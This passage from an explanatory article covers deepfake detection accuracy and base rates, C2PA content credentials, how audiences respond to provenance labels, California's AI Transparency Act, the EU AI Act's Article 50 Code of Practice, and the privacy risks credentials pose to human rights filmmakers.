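England and Malvar of Microsoft dismissed detection in 2020, but they helped write the company's 2026 report, which gives detectors a continuing role. Young and colleagues speculate, based on their tests so far, that Microsoft's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on media from known generators when nobody is trying to evade them.

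Detectors perform much worse on harder material. The report cites a 2025 paper in which the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors (the share of their alarms that were correct) fell below 70% on a difficult benchmark. It also cites a 2024 study of deliberate evasion, in which some detectors caught fewer than 70% of deepfakes and others fewer than 30%. Both studies predate the current generators, so neither measures how well detectors work on the fakes of late 2026. Pictures in which AI has replaced only one area are harder to detect than fully synthetic ones, and cloned speech is hard to detect because voices, languages and recording quality vary so much.

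Even 95% accuracy can mislead a busy desk. Suppose that a detector flags 95% of fakes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips (its false-alarm rate). The desk runs it on 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. The detector flags 95 of the fakes, but it also flags 5% of the 900 genuine clips, which is 45. If only 10 of the 1,000 clips are fake, the average results look quite different:

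| | 100 fakes in 1,000 clips | 10 fakes in 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Fakes missed | 5 | 0.5 |
| Genuine clips flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 68% | 16% |

The detector has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in both columns, but in the column with fewer fakes, genuine clips trigger about five in six alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of clips that are fake.

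An alarm is therefore more likely to be correct for a clip that the desk already had reason to doubt than for one picked at random from a day's uploads. If forgers adapt until the detector catches only 30 of the 100 fakes, while its false-alarm rate stays the same, 70 fakes get through and 45 of the 75 alarms are false.

Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on images that attackers had manipulated cut the success rate of one type of attack from 41% to 2%. The company expects this to stop less sophisticated attackers. It also recommends giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting how often those partners can use them, and withholding exact scores, which attackers can use to refine their fakes.

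The main reason to use both credentials and detectors is that they fail in different cases. A detector needs no cooperation from the person who made the file, so it can examine a fake from an open-source generator that adds neither a manifest nor a watermark. A credential can help when a detector wrongly flags a genuine report, such as the broadcaster's flood video, because a valid signature shows that the broadcaster stands behind it. Neither tool helps much with an unsigned eyewitness video that the detector doesn't flag, or with real footage from an older flood presented as current.

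### How audiences respond to labels

Most people will never run these checks and will see only what an app shows them, if anything. IPTC says most viewers see no credential unless they install a browser extension or use a site such as LinkedIn. When Young and colleagues posted one AI-generated image with a credential on several platforms, LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to declare the content AI-generated. A viewer could see a signed record on one site and an uploader's own declaration on another, with little to indicate that the signed record is stronger evidence.

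One study that IPTC recommends to publishers, by the Norwegian research centre MediaFutures, examined how about 6,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway understood C2PA labels. Its main result is its title, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*. The result is encouraging for publishers that have to justify the cost of signing.

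Trust in a platform is a different measure from the ability to judge an individual report. If a label raises trust equally in an accurate flood report and in a staged video that a broadcaster signed by mistake, average trust goes up, but viewers are no better at telling the two apart. To test whether credentials raise trust in the right items, researchers would need to show people true and false reports, with and without credentials, and measure whether credentials widen the gap in trust between the true reports and the false ones. Young and colleagues call for research on how people respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned media, and expect suspicion of unsigned files to increase as credentials spread.

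## Requiring credentials by law and protecting privacy

Project Origin's founders expected publishers to sign genuine news voluntarily. Governments have mostly used the same tools to make AI companies mark what their systems produce. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would develop watermarks, provenance data or both, so that users could recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, a 2024 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveyed these methods. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies published guidance on Content Credentials, including advice on preserving provenance data. IPTC cites the NIST and NSA documents as outside reviews of C2PA's technology, but both predate the security analysis of April 2026.

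These documents were not legally binding, but binding rules followed. Most of the binding rules that Young and colleagues list concern AI output. Since January 2026, South Korea has required providers to tell users when realistic voices, images or videos come from an AI system. China also requires labels, and forbids organisations and individuals from deleting, altering or concealing them.

### California's AI Transparency Act

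California passed its Act in 2024 and later postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Two amendments became law on 30 September 2026, so older summaries, including the one in Microsoft's report, are out of date. The duties now start on these dates:

| Who must act | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to read it |
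| Sites offering AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer a generator that omits the mark |
| Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | Detect and display provenance data, and not strip it |
| Camera, phone and recorder makers | 1 January 2028, for new devices | Embed provenance data by default |

One of the amendments, SB 1000, rewrote the duties of AI providers. In the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a provider is anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. A newsroom that only uses another company's generator is not a provider.

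As far as technically feasible, the hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. It can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. It must work with recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with".

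The Act requires no mark for minor changes, which include adjusting brightness, resizing and cropping. This means a photographer's colour correction doesn't need an AI mark. But an AI tool could also crop the rescue boats out of a flood photograph, and the result would need no mark.

The provider's free tool must let users upload a file or paste a link. SB 1000 renamed it from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool only has to recognise content from the provider's own system. The amendment also dropped a duty to offer users a visible label. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it lets providers rely on a suitable third-party tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

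The rule for download sites could make it harder to find generators that add neither a manifest nor a watermark, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can still disable the code that adds these marks.

The other amendment, which GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces, sets duties for social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must indicate whether provenance data or a signature identifies an item as AI-made, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device such as a camera. They must name the AI system or device, disclose whether the item has any digital signatures, and let users inspect the data. As far as technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip provenance data about the system or device, or any digital signature, when users upload, view or download a file.

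The Act does not require the credential to remain valid. If a platform keeps the manifest but still recompresses the picture, viewers could see a warning on a genuine photograph where today they see nothing.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets the rules for camera makers, and the later amendments left them in place. The rules cover devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from 2028, including phones and voice recorders. The hidden data must name the manufacturer and the device and give the date and time, but it need not include the user's name or location. Manufacturers must embed the data by default but also give users "the option" to include it, which suggests that users can switch it off. If phone makers comply by signing the data, far more eyewitness footage could have a credential, although older phones will remain in use for years.

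### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that California state senator Josh Becker worked with EU lawmakers on the legislation. Article 50 also began to apply on 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, so that grace period is now over.

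The EU requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. California requires no mark on text. The EU also regulates "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use AI systems. They must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Different rules apply to text that has undergone human review and is under editorial responsibility. A broadcaster that uses a realistic AI reconstruction of a flood may have to label it, even if another company made the generator. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

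Article 50 sets the goal, and the Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, describes how to meet it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged it adequate for showing compliance. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Under the Code, AI providers should mark content in two ways, as IPTC (2026) explains. The first is metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and, where the system has access to the time, a timestamp. The second is an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional.

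Signatories must also give the public a free way to detect their marks. Currently, a fact-checker has to try each company's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must either adopt a shared method of sending a file to the right detector or add readable information to the file that identifies the detector.

### What signed news gains

Neither law names C2PA. California's law refers to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, a phrase that could describe several formats. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the EU Code's description of signed metadata.

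California's Act does more for news publishers, largely as a side effect. It bans platforms from stripping digital signatures whether or not AI made the content, so from January a platform that receives the broadcaster's signed flood video should keep the signature. The Act expressly requires the platform to disclose that a signature exists, but not whose it is. A more general duty to show information about the content's "authenticity, origin, or history" might cover the publisher's name. If it does not, a platform could name the camera and leave out the BBC. The Act also does not require platforms to check IPTC's list of verified publishers. The platform rules do not cover news sites or their delivery networks, so publishers have to stop their own systems from stripping manifests.

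The EU Code has no equivalent rule for social platforms. It does ask AI companies to keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a user feeds a marked file into their systems. IPTC thinks AI companies' detection tools may also have to show publishers' metadata in their results. Several news sites, including Delfi and 15min in Lithuania, have signed the Code's section for deployers, which commits them to labelling AI content but not to signing their journalism.

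The British government is trying something closer to Project Origin's idea. On 6 October 2026 it announced that it would attach credentials to some of its own digital content in a trial lasting several weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* suggests that the public, journalists and fact-checkers use tools such as Adobe's Inspect to confirm that an item came from an official channel. This could help a reporter expose a forged ministerial statement, but it will do less for people who see the forgery on a phone and don't think to upload it to a separate website.

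### Microsoft's objections

Young and colleagues argue that legislators have asked for marks more durable than anyone can make. Novices can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks. The Microsoft report cites research in which attackers removed such watermarks almost perfectly, with little loss of image or sound quality. Signed metadata alone is also inadequate, since a screenshot removes it.

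California has answered part of this objection by dropping visible labels from the Act. It still requires hidden marks to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Providers aren't required to do the impossible, but they and the courts have to work out how durable a mark must be, and companies have an incentive to argue that little is feasible. Microsoft has an interest in this dispute because it sells AI generators, although the research on removing watermarks does not rely on Microsoft's claims.

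Microsoft's other main objection is that platforms could display forged provenance data. Older photo metadata formats, such as Exif and IPTC's own fields, are also widely adopted standards, but they are usually unsigned and anyone can edit them. A forger could generate a picture of a flood, write a camera's name into its Exif data and upload it. A platform that displays whatever provenance data it finds would then present the fake as a photograph.

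The September amendments reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. The display must indicate "reliably" whether the data identifies an item as AI-made or camera-made, and it must disclose whether a signature is present. But the Act does not limit the duty to signed data. Platforms could solve much of the problem by showing camera claims only when a valid signature supports them, or by clearly separating signed from unsigned data, as Young and colleagues recommend.

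They also fear that visible labels will mislead people once forgers start adding them to real footage, and that viewers who trust a label won't open the signed record behind it. They want one standard mark worldwide. The EU has designed a set of icons, but deployers don't have to use them.

### How a credential can expose its maker

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, illustrates the privacy problem with a filmmaker whose editing software records her identity. Suppose she films police beating protesters in a country where publishing such footage is dangerous. Her phone writes the time and place into a manifest. She then blurs the protesters' faces in an editing program where she is logged in under her own name. The program adds her name to the manifest, perhaps because she once agreed to this for her commercial work. It may also keep a thumbnail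 of the clip from before she blurred it.

She exports the video and sends it to a friend, who posts it anonymously. If the platform keeps the manifest, a police officer can download the video, open it in a free validator, and read who edited it and where she filmed it. This record is harder for her to deny than ordinary metadata, which anyone might have typed in, because a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the program signed it.

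Deleting the manifest before sending the file would help, if she knew it was there, but a watermark could still lead the officer to a copy in a public registry. Under California's Act, a provider's tool may display someone's personal information only if that person consents after receiving a notice that the information "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation".

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* examines these risks across the whole system. The forum, a nonprofit research group, studied the specifications and interviewed people who had worked with them, finishing in June 2025. It points out that besides showing labels to viewers, C2PA produces detailed data, sometimes including precise locations, that any compatible program can read, store and share. Under the standard, developers should let people choose what to disclose, but the forum warns that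 products could override that choice.

In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA accepts that its tools "may result in human rights violations" and that governments might misuse them. These are potential harms, not documented cases of credentials exposing people. Few files have credentials so far, and platforms remove most of those credentials, so an absence of known victims would not be very reassuring.

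### When platforms may no longer strip

For years, platforms that deleted metadata also protected people who didn't know it was there. A duty to retain credentials removes some of that protection. California's legislators tried to limit this loss. Their law requires platforms to keep "system provenance data", which it defines as data that cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. A platform may therefore delete a filmmaker's name from an ordinary metadata field.

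Digital signatures pose a harder privacy problem, because the stripping ban covers all of them and the Act defines a signature as something that identifies "the user or entity" behind the signed information. An exception for personal information applies to the duties to detect and display provenance data, but not to the ban. If the filmmaker signed with a certificate in her own name, the platform would apparently have to keep the signature. Even where the Act allows a platform to remove a name, deleting it from a signed manifest can make the manifest fail validation. A platform facing daily penalties may find it simpler to keep all the provenance data.

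The ban applies to platforms, so the filmmaker may still strip the metadata from her own file before uploading it. The EU Code restricts users more, because AI companies that sign it must have terms of service that forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata from AI-generated content. If the filmmaker used a signatory's tool to give a witness a synthetic face, she could break those terms by removing the metadata. To help keep the metadata from exposing her, the Code discourages including privacy-sensitive details and encourages providers to store any that a user wants separately from the AI mark.

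Microsoft's remedy for reversal attacks is to show viewers more of the manifest, which also conflicts with privacy. In the filmmaker's case, the edit hid people's faces, and the thumbnail could reveal them. Young and colleagues call privacy a critical part of provenance law, but a platform cannot tell from the manifest alone whether someone made an edit to deceive viewers or to protect a source.

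A witness who films the police and leaves her video unsigned may not be believed. The World Privacy Forum found that missing C2PA data can count against a file. The police could sign their own video without any risk. The signature would prove only who published the video, but viewers who took it as a sign of honesty would trust the police video over hers.

### Opt-in identity, redaction and clean slate stamping

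Defenders of C2PA reply that identity is optional. IPTC stresses that nobody has to enter metadata that could endanger them. A manifest can identify a camera without identifying the person who used it, and California's rules for camera makers require no more than that. This protects people who understand the settings and whose software applies them correctly, but not people who forget an old setting or whose employer or platform insists on a name. Time and place can also identify a person when only a few people were there.

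Redaction lets someone remove sensitive information later. A program deletes an assertion, such as the location, from an earlier manifest and records the deletion in a new one, so that a validator does not flag the gap as tampering. In the filmmaker's case, it could remove the thumbnail of the unblurred faces. But C2PA prohibits redacting some kinds of assertion, and IPTC says that many tools don't yet support redaction well. C2PA's harms assessment says that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. For example, someone may already have saved the earlier file.

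IPTC advises deleting earlier manifests and signing afresh, which it calls "clean slate stamping". Until redaction works more widely, this can also protect sources. The filmmaker gives her footage to a newsroom and proves her identity privately. The newsroom checks the footage and replaces her manifest with its own. Viewers learn that the newsroom vouches for the video, but not who filmed it. IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, as saying that complete anonymity and verified authenticity cannot coexist, and that a trusted intermediary is the way around this.

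If the newsroom deletes an AI mark along with everything else, it must state the use of AI again in the new manifest, or the cleaned file will omit something its audience ought to know. When the picture comes from a company that follows the EU Code, deleting the original mark may also breach that company's terms, even if the newsroom replaces the mark.

Clean slate stamping also means that the public can trace footage back only as far as the newsroom. Outside investigators can no longer check whether or when a camera signed the footage, or what anyone changed before publication. If a staged video deceived the newsroom, the published manifest may contain nothing that reveals the mistake. The newsroom could keep the original signed file and show it to a court or another news organisation, but the police can also obtain a stored original through a search or a hack. A filmmaker who can't find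 a newsroom she trusts, or one that will take her story, still has to choose between identifying herself and publishing without a credential.
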